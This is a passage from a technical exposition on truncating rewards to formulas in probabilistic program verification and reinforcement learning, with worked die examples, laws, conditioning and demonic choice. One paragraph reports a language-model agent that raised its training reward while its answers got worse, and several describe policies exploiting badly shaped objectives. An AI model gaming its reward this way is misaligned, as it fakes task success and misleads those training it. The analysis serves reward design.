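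The assumption must hold for every policy. It fails for a loop in which the agent decides at each turn whether to stop, because one possible policy is to never stop. Capping the number of steps, as in the first example with its ten steps, is enough to make the assumption hold.

Without the assumption, ordinary program logic offers two models for what an infinite run should earn. *Partial Incorrectness Logic* (2025) gives the definitions. Total correctness requires a program to terminate and to satisfy the formula when it does. Partial correctness requires only that *if* the program terminates, it satisfies the formula. For an indicator reward, an infinite run accordingly earns 0 under the total reading and 1 under the partial one. *Foundations for Deductive Verification of Continuous Probabilistic Programs* (2025) relates the two expected values by an equation:

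partial value = total value + probability of never terminating.

If a program terminates almost surely, the last term is 0 and the two readings give the same value, so Pardo and colleagues do not have to choose between them.

Suppose a program stops with heads with probability 0.5, stops with tails with probability 0.3, and loops forever with probability 0.2. The total reading gives heads 0.5 and tails 0.3, and the partial reading gives 0.7 and 0.5. Neither pair adds up to 1, so we can't get the probability of ¬φ by subtracting the probability of φ from 1 in the same reading. We have to subtract the value from the other reading. For example, the partial value of heads, 0.7, is 1 minus the total value of tails, 0.3.

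With several policies, the equation holds for each policy separately but can fail for the guaranteed values. For example, with the program "x := H ⊓ loop forever" and the reward [x = H], the guaranteed value is 0 under the total reading, because the opponent can loop. Under the partial reading it is 1, because looping also earns 1. The guaranteed probability of never terminating is 0, because the opponent can choose to terminate, so adding it to the total value gives 0 instead of the partial value of 1.

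Under the partial reading, a learner can earn reward by never terminating. In "x := T ⊓ loop forever", no run produces heads, but a policy that loops forever would earn the full reward for x = H. Under the total reading, that policy earns nothing, so 0 is the natural value for an infinite run when the agent is trying to maximise the reward.

Rewards that arrive during the run avoid the question, since the agent has already collected them. If a run reaches φ at step 3 and stays there forever, a final-state reward gives it 0 under the total reading, a first-visit reward gives it 1, and the visit count is infinite. Discounting by 0.8 per step gives a finite total of 0.8³/0.2 = 2.56. The average reward per step over the first N steps approaches the long-run share of time spent in φ as N grows, which is 1 here.

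An implementation can lose these rewards by accident. Schröer and Katoen warn against counting in a variable during the run and giving the count as a reward at the end, because an infinite run never reaches that point. They discuss this for running times, where a program that loops forever would appear to take no time. Counting visits this way has the same flaw, so the run that stays in φ forever would score 0 instead of infinity.

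## Truncating a reward to a formula

An indicator reward pays the same amount in every state that satisfies the formula. A truncated reward keeps the differences between those states. In the notation of Pardo and colleagues, its value in a state σ is

(r↓φ)(σ) = r(σ) · [φ](σ).

The table shows the reward r(x) = x/6 on the fair die, truncated to odd(x) and to ¬odd(x).

| Outcome x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
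|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 | 21/36 |
| r↓odd(x) | 1/6 | 0 | 3/6 | 0 | 5/6 | 0 | 9/36 |
| r↓¬odd(x) | 0 | 2/6 | 0 | 4/6 | 0 | 6/6 | 12/36 |

The odd outcomes contribute 9/36 to the expected reward and the even ones 12/36, which together make the original 21/36.

The figure 9/36 mixes how often the formula holds with how much the satisfying outcomes are worth. Truncating to "x is 3 or 6" also gives 9/36, although that formula has probability 1/3 and odd(x) has probability 1/2. We can still bound the expected value of r↓φ if we know the probability of φ and the expected value of r. It is at most either of them, because r↓φ ≤ [φ] and r↓φ ≤ r in every state. For a lower bound, note that

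r + [φ] − 1 ≤ r↓φ

in every state. Where φ holds, both sides equal r, and where φ fails, the left side is r − 1, which is at most 0. The expected value of r↓φ is therefore at least the expected value of r plus the probability of φ minus 1. This is the earlier bound for conjunctions with a reward in place of one of the indicators. On the die, it places the expected value of r↓odd(x) between 3/36 and 18/36.

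We can apply the same restriction to the probabilities instead of the reward. *Complete Relational Logic for Infinite-Dimensional Quantum Programs with Unbounded Assertions* (2025) defines the restriction of a distribution to a condition, which keeps the distribution's value at each state where the condition is true and sets it to 0 elsewhere. An expected value sums probability times reward, so multiplying either factor by the indicator gives the same result. Restricting the die to odd outcomes and averaging r gives 9/36 again. The restricted probabilities add up to only 1/2, the probability of odd(x).

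### What truncation preserves

The indicator is 1 where φ holds, so every state that satisfies φ keeps its reward, which preserves the order of these states and the differences between their rewards. Multiplying a number between 0 and 1 by 0 or 1 keeps it in that range. Pardo and colleagues point out that r↓φ is therefore a valid reward function whenever r is, so their theorems about reward functions also apply to it.

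Truncation is monotonic, meaning that if r₁ ≤ r₂ in every state, then r₁↓φ ≤ r₂↓φ in every state. It is also linear:

(a·r₁ + r₂)↓φ = a·(r₁↓φ) + r₂↓φ.

A designer can add the terms of a reward before or after truncating them, with the same result. If φ implies ψ and r is non-negative, then r↓φ ≤ r↓ψ, because ψ keeps the reward in every state where φ does. The inequality can fail if r is negative. For example, if a state has a reward of −1 and satisfies ψ but not φ, truncating to φ raises its reward to 0, while truncating to ψ leaves it at −1.

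Three laws cover most calculations:

- 1↓φ = [φ]
- (r↓φ)↓ψ = r↓(φ ∧ ψ)
- r = r↓φ + r↓¬φ

The first law means that an indicator is a truncated constant. The second follows from [φ]·[ψ] = [φ ∧ ψ] and implies that the order of two truncations doesn't matter and that repeating one changes nothing. The split into r↓φ and r↓¬φ follows from [φ] + [¬φ] = 1. For formulas that may overlap, the law is r↓φ + r↓ψ = r↓(φ ∨ ψ) + r↓(φ ∧ ψ). With "odd" and "prime" on the die, the expected values are 9/36 + 10/36 on the left and 11/36 + 8/36 on the right.

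Engineers often replace the exact indicator with a smooth gate, which takes values between 0 and 1. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) does this for a servicing spacecraft that must approach an object, grasp it with its arms and stop it from tumbling. Some reward terms are multiplied by a gate g, and others by its complement 1 − g. Because the two gates add up to 1, the total reward available to the arms stays roughly constant as the distance changes, but the behaviour being rewarded changes. The terms for stabilising the object are multiplied by a product of two gates, the counterpart of a conjunction, so nudging the object before the arms have a proper grasp gives no reward.

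The split r = g·r + (1 − g)·r holds for any gate g, but the other laws require every value of g to be 0 or 1. Applying a gate of 1/2 twice leaves a quarter of the reward, while applying it once leaves half. Multiplying a reward by both g and 1 − g also leaves a quarter of it when g = 1/2, whereas r↓(φ ∧ ¬φ) is always 0.

### What truncation loses

All violating states earn 0, so r↓φ does not distinguish between them. When the die reward is truncated to odd(x), a 2 and a 6 both earn 0, although they originally earned 2/6 and 1. Truncation can also reverse the order between a satisfying and a violating state. A 6 originally earned more than a 1, but after truncation the 1 earns 1/6 and the 6 earns 0.

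This matters for learning if nearly all runs violate the formula. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the problem in the training of a language-model agent. The designers wanted to reward certain behaviours as well as correct answers, and the model found ways to raise its reward while its answers got worse. They then put the behavioural terms behind a smooth gate that depended on correctness, and the exploitation stopped. The gate worked because it used F1, which gives partial credit, so it was open on a meaningful fraction of runs. If the score is close to 0 on almost every run, the behavioural terms never reach the learner. The paper lists three remedies: training on examples first, adding partial credit, or starting with easier tasks. An exact indicator of "the answer is correct" would be stricter than F1, since it would be 0 for an almost correct answer.

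A truncated reward can also leave it unclear whether a state satisfied the formula. Suppose the base reward is (x − 1)/5, so that an outcome of 1 earns 0. Truncating it to odd(x) gives 2/5 for 3, 4/5 for 5 and 0 for everything else. Truncating it to odd(x) ∧ prime(x) gives the same function, although 1 satisfies the first formula and violates the second. The truncated reward r↓φ is positive exactly where φ holds and r is positive. Two formulas produce the same truncated reward if and only if they agree in every state where r is not 0. We can therefore recover φ from r↓φ only if r is positive in every state that satisfies φ.

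One way to guarantee this is to lift the base reward before truncating. If we replace r with 1/2 + r/2, every satisfying state earns at least 1/2. By linearity and the law 1↓φ = [φ], the truncated reward becomes

(1/2)·[φ] + (1/2)·(r↓φ).

For the example with (x − 1)/5 and odd(x), the expected value is 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/5 = 7/20. The drawback is that the designer again has to choose a magnitude, because the size of the lift determines how much satisfying the formula counts relative to the base reward.

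### Demonic choice and the two parts

For a fixed policy, the expected values of r↓φ and r↓¬φ add up to that of r. With demonic choice, the guaranteed values generally don't. Take the program "roll the die ⊓ x := 3", again with r(x) = x/6:

| Reward | Roll | x := 3 | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 21/36 | 18/36 | 18/36 |
| r↓odd(x) | 9/36 | 18/36 | 9/36 |
| r↓¬odd(x) | 12/36 | 0 | 0 |

The guaranteed values of the parts add up to 9/36, half of the 18/36 guaranteed for the whole. Rolling is worst for the odd part and setting x to 3 is worst for the even part, but no policy can do both. In the extreme case, the demonic coin with a constant reward of 1, the parts for heads and tails each have a guaranteed value of 0, while the whole has a guaranteed value of 1.

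The sum can never be too large, however. Pardo and colleagues prove that

E_σ(r₁) + E_σ(r₂) ≤ E_σ(r₁ + r₂)

for any two reward functions. Under each policy, the expected value of r₁ + r₂ is the sum of the two expected values, and each of these is at least its own infimum. The sum of the infima is therefore a lower bound for every policy, including the worst one for r₁ + r₂. The two sides are equal if a single policy is worst for both rewards. This happens in "roll the die ⊓ x := 2", where setting x to 2 gives 0 for the odd part, 12/36 for the even part and 12/36 for the whole.

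*A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* gives a milder example, a demonic choice between a coin that shows heads with probability 1/3 and one that shows heads with probability 2/3. Heads and tails each have a guaranteed probability of 1/3, so they sum to 2/3 instead of 1. With two coins, the shortfall equals the difference between their probabilities of heads, which is only 0.02 for McIver and Morgan's nearly fair coin.

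Adding the guaranteed values of the parts is therefore safe in verification, since at worst it gives a lower bound that is lower than necessary. For a learner that maximises, the inequality is reversed, and adding the maxima of the parts can overestimate the total. For example, a program from Verscht and colleagues sets (x, y) to either (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the maxima of x and y add up to 2, although x + y is always 1.

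Verscht and colleagues keep the set of pairs that a single policy can achieve instead of two separate maxima. A policy may choose between the branches at random, so the set contains the whole line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). It also contains all smaller pairs, because the numbers are treated as lower bounds that a policy must meet. The largest value of x + y in this set is 1, which is the correct maximum for the whole. Their method works backwards through a program, and at each choice it combines the sets of the two branches and adds all mixtures between them.

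Part of linearity still holds under demonic choice. Multiplying a reward by a non-negative constant multiplies its guaranteed value by the same constant, and a larger reward never has a smaller guaranteed value. *Aiming Low Is Harder* (Hark, Kaminski and colleagues, 2019) lists full linearity among the basic properties of the backward calculation, but it considers programs without demonic choice.

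### Folding a precondition into a bound

Pardo and colleagues introduced truncation for use on lower-bound functions rather than on an agent's rewards. Often we can prove [s]_b φ₂, the guarantee that φ₂ holds after s with probability at least b, only for starting states that meet some precondition φ₁. Their theorem on implication elimination moves the precondition into the bound:

φ₁ → [s]_b φ₂ is valid if and only if [s]_(b↓φ₁) φ₂ is valid,

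where "valid" means true in every starting state. The proof considers one starting state at a time.

Suppose first that the state satisfies φ₁. Then the implication is true exactly when [s]_b φ₂ is. The truncated bound equals b in this state, so the formula on the right is true under the same condition.

Suppose instead that the state violates φ₁. The implication is then automatically true. The formula on the right is also true, because its truncated bound is 0 and every probability is at least 0. The two formulas therefore agree in every state.

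A player who switches in the Monty Hall game has a guaranteed 2/3 probability of winning. We can write this as an implication with the precondition switch = true, or as a bound for all players that equals 2/3 if switch is true and 0 otherwise. A player who stays with her first door still wins with probability 1/3, so the 0 is only a lower bound on her chance of winning. When 0 is a reward, by contrast, the agent actually receives it, and it is the lowest reward available. Multiplying r by [φ] therefore lowers what an agent receives when r is a reward, but only weakens a claim about the program when r is a bound.

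We can recover the missing information by proving a second implication, with the precondition switch = false and the bound 1/3. Exactly one of the preconditions holds in each state, so the truncated bounds combine into

(2/3)↓(switch = true) + (1/3)↓(switch = false).

If preconditions overlap, we must take the larger bound in each state instead of the sum. Otherwise, proving the bound of 2/3 twice would give a probability of at least 4/3, which is impossible.

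The idea is older than the notation r↓φ. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* writes p·[A] ≤ wp.Com.[B] to mean that the program Com takes a state satisfying A to one satisfying B with probability at least p. The left side is p truncated to A, so the inequality is trivially true where A fails. In their proof system for the logic, Johnsen and colleagues keep preconditions in a separate list of assumptions. They also assume, for simplicity, that bounds don't depend on the program's variables, which rules out a bound that is 2/3 for some players and 0 for others.

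### Running one program after another

The sequencing theorem uses a truncated bound as a reward. Suppose we know what the program s₂ guarantees when it starts in a state satisfying φ₁, and we want a guarantee for s₁ followed by s₂. The theorem states:

if φ₁ → [s₂]_b φ₂ is valid, then [s₁; s₂]_c φ₂ holds, with c = E_⟨ε,s₁⟩(b↓φ₁).

Here ε is the starting valuation, and c is the guaranteed expected value of b↓φ₁ after s₁ alone. Each final state of s₁ "earns" the probability of success that s₂ guarantees from there. The proof has three steps:

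1. By implication elimination, b↓φ₁ is a lower bound on the probability of φ₂ after s₂, whatever state s₂ starts in.
2. A smaller reward has a smaller guaranteed expected value. So c is at most the value we would get by rewarding the final states of s₁ with the exact guaranteed probability of φ₂ after s₂.
3. That value is at most the guaranteed probability of φ₂ after the whole program, because an opponent who picks the worst policy for s₂ anew in each intermediate state has at least as much freedom as one who must use a single policy throughout.

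Step 3 needs only an inequality, but the corresponding rule in the backward calculation is an equation, so it does not loosen the bound. If the bound is too low, the cause is b or the truncation.

The earlier game, in which we roll the die and then win with probability x/6, shows how much each can lower the bound. With b(x) = x/6 and no precondition, the theorem gives the exact probability of winning, 21/36. With the same b and the precondition x ≥ 4, it gives (4/6 + 5/6 + 6/6)/6 = 15/36, because the truncation leaves out the 6/36 chance of rolling below 4 and then winning. If we also replace b with the constant 2/3, the bound drops to 12/36, the same value as the nested formula gave. With the precondition odd(x) and b(x) = x/6, we get 9/36, which is the truncated reward from the start of the section and is here a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of winning.

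Pardo and colleagues apply the theorem to a program that tosses a coin n times and counts the ones in a variable c. Each toss gives 0 with probability μ. If c is 0 after the first toss, it is still 0 at the end with probability μ^(n−1). Truncating this probability to c = 0 and using it as the reward for the first toss gives μ · μ^(n−1) = μ^n, the probability that every toss gives 0.

For the result c = 1, truncating to c = 1 after the first toss gives (1 − μ)μ^(n−1). This is the probability of the one path where the first toss gives 1 and all others give 0. For three fair tosses it is 1/8, while the probability of ending with c = 1 is 3/8. The truncation assigns 0 to the runs that start with a 0, although half of them also end with c = 1. Adding their contribution, 1/2 · 1/2 = 2/8, restores the full probability. Pardo and colleagues do the equivalent by adding up all the paths that satisfy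 the formula.

### Conditionals and loops

The backward rules for programs contain the same products, most directly in the rule for observe(φ), a statement that some versions of pGCL use to discard runs that violate φ. In *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams*, this rule keeps the reward in states that satisfy φ and returns 0 elsewhere. With r(x) = x/6, the program "Roll the die; observe odd(x)" therefore has the value 9/36.

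With V₁ and V₂ for the values of the two branches, the rule for "if G then s₁ else s₂" becomes

V₁↓G + V₂↓¬G.

For example, the program "if odd(x) then skip else roll again" has an expected reward of x/6 in odd states and 21/36 in even ones. If we roll the die before running the program, the expected reward is 9/36 + 1/2 · 21/36 = 39/72, or about 0.54. This is slightly less than the 0.58 for a single roll, because rerolling the even outcomes replaces an average reward of 4/6 with one of 21/36.

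This sum is exact even when the branches contain demonic choice. The program checks the guard G before it enters either branch, so in each starting state one of the two terms is 0 and the other is the value of the branch that runs. Additivity failed earlier because we split a reward by what holds at the end of the program, which the opponent can still influence.

The logic of Pardo and colleagues has a separate rule for each branch of the conditional "if G then s₁ else s₂". If G holds and s₁ guarantees φ with probability at least b₁, then so does the conditional. The same applies to s₂ and b₂ when ¬G holds. Implication elimination lets us combine the two bounds into the single bound b₁↓G + b₂↓¬G.

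Long chains of conditionals make these sums very long. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* considers a program that tosses a fair coin for each positive number in an array of N numbers and sets x to 0 on heads. Multiplying out the rule for each conditional gives 2^N truncated terms, one for each pattern of positive and non-positive entries. But if k entries are positive, the expected final value of x is its initial value divided by 2^k, so there are only N + 1 different results. The method stores such functions as diagrams in which equal parts appear only once. For this program, the diagrams grow quadratically with N instead of exponentially. In the experiments, the method could verify a network protocol with 25 participants, up from 5.

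For a loop "while G do s", let B(V) be the value of one run of the body s with V as its reward. The value of the loop satisfies

V = r↓¬G + B(V)↓G.

If the guard fails, the loop stops and yields r; otherwise the body runs once and the loop starts over. Schröer and Katoen use the standard form of this equation, where V is the smallest function that satisfies it. V has to be the smallest because "while true do skip" reduces the equation to V = V, which every function satisfies. The smallest solution is 0, so a loop that never ends yields no reward.

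We can compute this solution by starting with V = 0 and repeatedly substituting the result into the right-hand side. For the loop "while x is even, roll again", the value in odd states is x/6 from the first step on. In even states, successive steps give 0, 9/36, 13.5/36, 15.75/36 and so on. Each value is 9/36 plus half the previous one, because odd rolls contribute 9/36 to the expected value and even rolls occur half the time. The limit is 18/36, or 1/2, the average reward of the three odd faces.

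Pardo and colleagues prove only that we may unroll a loop once, replacing "while G do s" with "if G then (s; while G do s) else skip". Repeating this works if the number of rounds has a known limit. Otherwise, the usual method is to guess a function I and check it with a single run of the body. For an upper bound, Hark and colleagues give the condition

r↓¬G + B(I)↓G ≤ I,

which is sufficient for every loop. Reversing the inequality does not always give a valid lower bound.

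*A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* states when it does. Suppose I is bounded, the loop ends with probability 1, and

I↓G ≤ B(I).

Then I at the start is at most the expected value of I at the end. The truncation on the left removes the requirement in states where the guard fails, since the body doesn't run there. For the rerolling loop, let I be x/6 in odd states and 1/2 in even ones. For one roll, B(I) = 1/2, and I is also 1/2 in even states, so the condition holds. Without the truncation, it would fail at x = 5, where I is 5/6, even though the loop has already stopped. Because I also meets the condition for an upper bound, the exact value of the loop in even states is 1/2.

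The lower bound requires the loop to terminate. The same paper gives an example of a loop that starts with x = 1 and runs while x is not 0. From 1 it moves to 0 or 2 with probability 1/2 each, and once at 2 it stays there. Let I(x) = x/2. The body preserves the expected value of I from both 1 and 2, so the check succeeds and would give a lower bound of 1/2 at the start. But the loop can stop only at x = 0, where I is 0, so its actual value is 0.

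## Conditioning, assuming and penalising compared with truncation

Truncating a reward to φ sets it to 0 in every state that violates φ. Three other operations are easy to confuse with truncation because they also leave the reward unchanged where φ holds. Conditioning discards the violating runs and averages over the rest. Assuming φ gives violating states the highest possible reward, which is 1 for rewards between 0 and 1. Penalising subtracts a fixed amount, here 1, from the reward of a violating state. The table applies all of them to the fair die with r(x) = x/6 and the formula odd(x).

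| Outcome x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward r | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 | 0.583 |
| Truncating | 1/6 | 0 | 3/6 | 0 | 5/6 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Conditioning | 1/6 | – | 3/6 | – | 5/6 | – | 0.5 |
| Assuming | 1/6 | 1 | 3/6 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Penalising | 1/6 | −4/6 | 3/6 | −2/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 0.083 |

For a fixed policy and rewards between 0 and 1, the penalised value is always the lowest, followed by the truncated, conditional and assumed values. All four equal the expected base reward if φ is certain. If φ has probability 0, truncating gives 0, assuming gives 1, and the conditional value is undefined because it would require dividing by 0.

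A penalty of size c turns the reward into r − c·[¬φ], with expected value E(r) − c·Pr(¬φ). For c = 1 this is r + [φ] − 1, which was used above as a lower bound on r↓φ. A penalty keeps the differences between violating states, so a 6 still earns more than a 2, but the designer has to choose c. With c = 1/2, a 6 would earn 1/2 and a 1 only 1/6, even though the 6 violates φ and the 1 satisfies it. The smallest penalty that rules out such reversals for every reward between 0 and 1 is c = 1.

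The penalised value depends on the formula only through its probability. The formulas odd(x) and x ≥ 4 both have probability 1/2, so penalising gives 3/36 for each. Truncating gives 9/36 for odd(x) and 15/36 for x ≥ 4, because the truncated value depends on which faces keep their reward.

### Conditioning on an observation

The backward rule for the statement observe(φ) only truncates the reward, which gives 9/36 on the die. To average over the remaining runs, Jansen and colleagues divide this value by the probability that a run passes the observation:

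E(r | φ) = E(r↓φ) / Pr(φ).

This is the conditional expected reward. On the die it is (9/36)/(1/2) = 1/2, the average reward of the three odd faces.

The rerolling loop "while x is even, roll again" had the same value because, without demonic choice, we can replace observations by restarting the program from its initial state until a run passes all of them. Jansen and colleagues prove this and use it to get a fair coin from a biased one, by tossing the biased coin twice and observing that the results differ. If heads has probability 0.9, heads–tails and tails–heads each have probability 0.09, so when the results differ, the first toss is equally likely to be heads or tails. Truncating the reward "first toss is heads" to the same formula instead gives 0.09. Conversely, if every round of a loop starts afresh, we can replace the loop with a single round followed by an observation without changing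 the value, and we don't have to guess a function I for the loop.

An observation can change the probabilities of choices made before it. Suppose a fair coin sets x to 0 or 1, and y is then 0 with probability 4/5 if x = 0 and 1/2 if x = 1. A run passes observe(y = 0) with probability 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. Among the passing runs, x = 0 has probability 0.4/0.65 = 8/13, up from 1/2.

If some runs never end, we also have to decide whether to count them in the denominator. For example, a program might loop forever with probability 1/2 and otherwise toss two fair coins and observe at least one head. The probability of ending with heads on the second coin is 1/4. Jansen and colleagues count an infinite run as passing, since it never violates an observation, so they divide by 1/2 + 1/2 · 3/4 = 7/8 and get 2/7. The programming language R2 divides by the probability of ending and passing, 3/8, and gets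 2/3. The two conventions agree when the program terminates almost surely.

### Conditioning with demonic choice

With several policies, the guaranteed conditional value is the infimum of the quotient over the policies, because the numerator and the denominator must come from the same policy. We can't compute the two infima separately and divide them.

The backward calculation fails too. Jansen and colleagues prove that no semantics can define the conditional value step by step over the program, as the backward rules do for a truncated reward. They make two assumptions about such a semantics:

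- The value of a probabilistic choice depends only on the values of its branches and on the probability.
- The value of a demonic choice is the value of one of its branches, selected by looking at those two values alone.

In their counterexample, the reward is the final value of x. The program tosses a fair coin to choose between x := 1 and a demonic choice. The demonic choice is between x := 2 and a second fair coin toss, which either discards the run with observe(false) or sets x to 2.2 (2 + ε, where ε is a small number, set to 0.2 here).

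Taken alone, the branches have conditional values 2 and 2.2, so the opponent should pick x := 2. In the whole program, that gives (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. The other branch gives

(1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · 2.2) / (3/4) = 1.4,

which is lower. Half of that branch's runs disappear, which leaves more weight on x := 1. If we replace x := 1 with x := 3, the values become 2.5 and about 2.73, and x := 2 is the worse branch again. The right selection therefore depends on code outside the demonic choice.

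The theorem does not rule out methods that postpone the selection. For each branch, we could record the truncated value and the probability of passing, which here gives (2, 1) and (1.1, 0.5). If we carry both pairs back to the start and divide only there, we get 1.5 and 1.4 and can take the minimum. The drawback is that the number of pairs can grow with every demonic choice.

For finite MDPs there are better methods. The older one restarts a run as soon as it can no longer meet the condition, by redirecting those transitions to the initial state. This creates cycles, which make the numerical solution slow. Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, avoid the cycles. To check whether some policy reaches a goal G with conditional probability at least λ, given evidence E, they maximise

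Pr(G and E) − λ · Pr(E)

over the policies that can reach E, and test whether the result is at least 0. They then narrow down λ by repeated bisection. In an MDP without cycles, each test takes time linear in its size, and on their benchmarks the method was up to several orders of magnitude faster than restarting.

### Why a learner should not maximise the conditional value

Because of the minus sign in that expression, using a conditional value as a training objective rewards a policy for making the evidence less likely. Suppose policy A satisfies φ with probability 0.1 and earns 0.9 on average when it does, while policy B satisfies φ with probability 0.9 and earns 0.6 on average when it does.

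| Value | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Assumed | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Penalised by 1 | −0.81 to 0.09 | 0.44 to 0.54 |

The penalised values depend on what the violating runs earn before the penalty, but B has the higher value in every case. Conditioning on φ gives A the higher value, although A violates the specification nine times out of ten. Assuming φ favours A by an even wider margin, and would give a policy that always violates φ the full value of 1.

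*Partial and Conditional Expectations in Markov Decision Processes with Integer Weights* (Piribauer and Baier, 2019) compares the truncated and the conditional value for rewards that accumulate until the agent reaches a goal. In one example, the agent can stop at any time and keep its total, or gamble, which changes the total by +1 or −2 with equal probability. A policy that stops at a total of k reaches it with probability 1/φ^k, where φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio, and otherwise gambles forever and earns 0. Its truncated value is k/φ^k, which is highest at k = 2, at about 0.76. Its conditional value is k, so a learner could always raise it by waiting for a larger total, even though the policy already succeeds in fewer than 1% of runs at k = 10.

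They also prove an equivalence that explains the behaviour. For any policy that satisfies φ with positive probability,

E(r | φ) ≥ θ if and only if E((r − θ)↓φ) ≥ 0.

To reach a conditional value of θ, a learner in effect subtracts θ from the reward before truncating it, then maximises the result. A state that satisfies φ but has a reward below θ then scores less than 0, which is worse than violating φ. With θ = 0.7, policy A scores 0.09 − 0.07 = 0.02 and policy B scores 0.54 − 0.63 = −0.09.

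The same incentive can make a policy choose a branch that is worse in every other respect. *noDice* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2026) gives a program that wins with probability 0.75 in half of its runs. In the other half, the policy picks one of two branches. The first passes an observation with probability 0.5 and then wins with probability 0.5. In the second, both probabilities are 0.05. The conditional probability of winning is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67, with the first branch and 0.37625/0.525, or about 0.72, with the second. The second is higher because it discards nearly all the runs in which the policy would do badly. The truncated values are 0.5 and about 0.38, so a learner that maximised them would take the first branch.

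Conditional values can also be harder to optimise. If rewards accumulate along the run, the best action may depend on the total so far. Deciding whether any policy exceeds a given conditional value is then PSPACE-complete even without cycles, so no efficient algorithm is known. Rewards given only in final states avoid this difficulty, because (r − θ)↓φ is again a final-state reward.

### Assert and assume

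HeyVL, the verification language of Schröer and colleagues, has a statement for truncating and one for assuming. Let V be the value of the rest of the program. Putting a statement in front of it changes the value as follows:

- assert ψ gives min(ψ, V).
- assume ψ gives ψ → V, which is ∞ where ψ ≤ V and V elsewhere.

Here ψ can be any quantity, so "assert 1/2" caps the value at 1/2. If ψ is the 0/∞ embedding ?(φ), assert gives exactly V↓φ, and assume gives V where φ holds and ∞ elsewhere. In the die example, assuming odd(x) would therefore make the expected value ∞. The program "roll the die; assert 1; assume ?(odd(x))" caps the value at 1 and yields the 0.75 in the first table.

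When the top value is 1, assuming φ turns r into 1 − (1 − r)↓φ. This truncates the shortfall 1 − r to φ, so states that violate φ get the value 1. In the die example, the truncated shortfall has expected value 1/4.

The two statements are also linked through lower bounds. For any bound b,

b↓φ ≤ V in every state if and only if b ≤ (?(φ) → V) in every state.

We can handle a precondition by truncating the bound, as Pardo and colleagues do, or by assuming the precondition at the start of the program. In the Monty Hall game, we can prove the bound (2/3)↓(switch = true), or put "assume ?(switch = true)" first and prove the constant 2/3. Assumptions need care, because "assume ?(false)" makes the value ∞ everywhere, so every lower bound is trivially true.

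HeyVL has no observe statement. Schröer and colleagues encode it as an assertion and handle the denominator, the probability of passing the observation, separately. In their example, three fair coins produce a number from 1 to 8, and an observation discards 7 and 8 to simulate a six-sided die. The truncated expected value is (1 + 2 + … + 6)/8 = 2.625, the probability of passing is 0.75, and the quotient is 3.5. Proving that the quotient is at most 3.5 takes two proofs, one of an upper bound of 2.625 on the numerator and one of a lower bound of 0.75 on the denominator.

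Their verifier for HeyVL programs is called Caesar. *Caesar* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2026) describes it after five years of development. The core language still lacks conditioning, but users can select the conditional semantics by annotating a procedure. Caesar translates a program and its bounds into inequalities and passes them to an automated solver, which may confirm them, refute them or fail to decide. Caesar can also export some programs to a model checker, which calculates expected values directly if there are finitely many states. Caesar warns users who combine a proof rule with the wrong kind of bound. For most loops, users still have to supply the function I, and the developers plan to automate the search for it, partly with language models.

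### Which question each operation answers

Suppose the die reward is a payout. Truncating gives the expected amount if an even roll forfeits the payout, which suits a learner that has to satisfy the specification and do well at the same time. Penalising gives the expected amount if we keep the payout but pay a fixed fine for an even roll, which makes sense when a violation has a known cost.

We assume φ when we want to know what we can promise if even rolls are not our responsibility. A programmer may assume that an input is positive because the calling program has to guarantee it. An agent that can itself influence whether φ holds should not be allowed to assume it.

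Conditioning gives the expected value once we know that φ holds. Gürtler and Kaminski use the example of a plane that is about to land while a vehicle crosses the runway. The vehicle starts on the left and advances at each step with probability 0.5 or 0.75, depending on its unknown speed. A sensor reports the correct position with probability 0.9 and a random one otherwise. After the readings "left", "on the runway" and "right", the probability that the vehicle is still on the runway is at most about 3.6%, whatever its speed at each step. The truncated value would be smaller because it includes the probability of getting these three readings, which is irrelevant to a crew that has already seen them.

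## Maximising a truncated reward

Truncating a reward discourages an agent from violating the formula only if the agent can earn more than 0 by satisfying it. Pardo and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are given only in final states, so no outcome is worse than 0 and no further reward follows a violation. Many rewards in reinforcement learning meet neither assumption. Even under both assumptions, the policy that maximises r↓φ may violate φ much of the time.

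### Negative rewards

Suppose a robot earns −1 per step until it reaches a target six steps away, so the direct route earns −6. The robot must not enter a zone next to the start. If we truncate the reward of each step to "the robot is outside the zone", steps into or within the zone earn 0. The best policy is then to enter the zone immediately and stay there, for a total of 0.

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, describe a milder form of this problem. They train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to work on the Moon. During training they multiply the reward by 1 − δ, where δ is 0 if the robot stays within its limits and rises towards 1 with the severity of a violation. Designers usually discourage high power consumption with a penalty, but the factor 1 − δ shrinks the penalty too.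 A robot that exceeds its torque limits also tends to use a lot of power, so the factor tends to weaken the penalty when power consumption is high.

The task reward shrinks by the same factor, though, so the multiplication raises the total for a violation only if the total is negative. With a task reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.6, δ = 0.25 lowers the total from 0.4 to 0.3. With a task reward of 0.2, the same δ raises the total from −0.4 to −0.3. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues rule out negative totals by making every term non-negative. They add exp(−ψ/μ) instead of subtracting the power consumption ψ. This term is 1 when the robot uses no power and approaches 0 as consumption grows. They use this form in all their experiments, so the results don't show how much it helps.

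### The choice of zero

Adding a large enough constant makes any reward with a lower bound non-negative. If the agent is paid once, at the end, adding a constant c doesn't change which policy is best. After truncation it can, because

(r + c)↓φ = r↓φ + c·[φ].

Raising every reward by c before truncating therefore adds a bonus of c for satisfying the formula.

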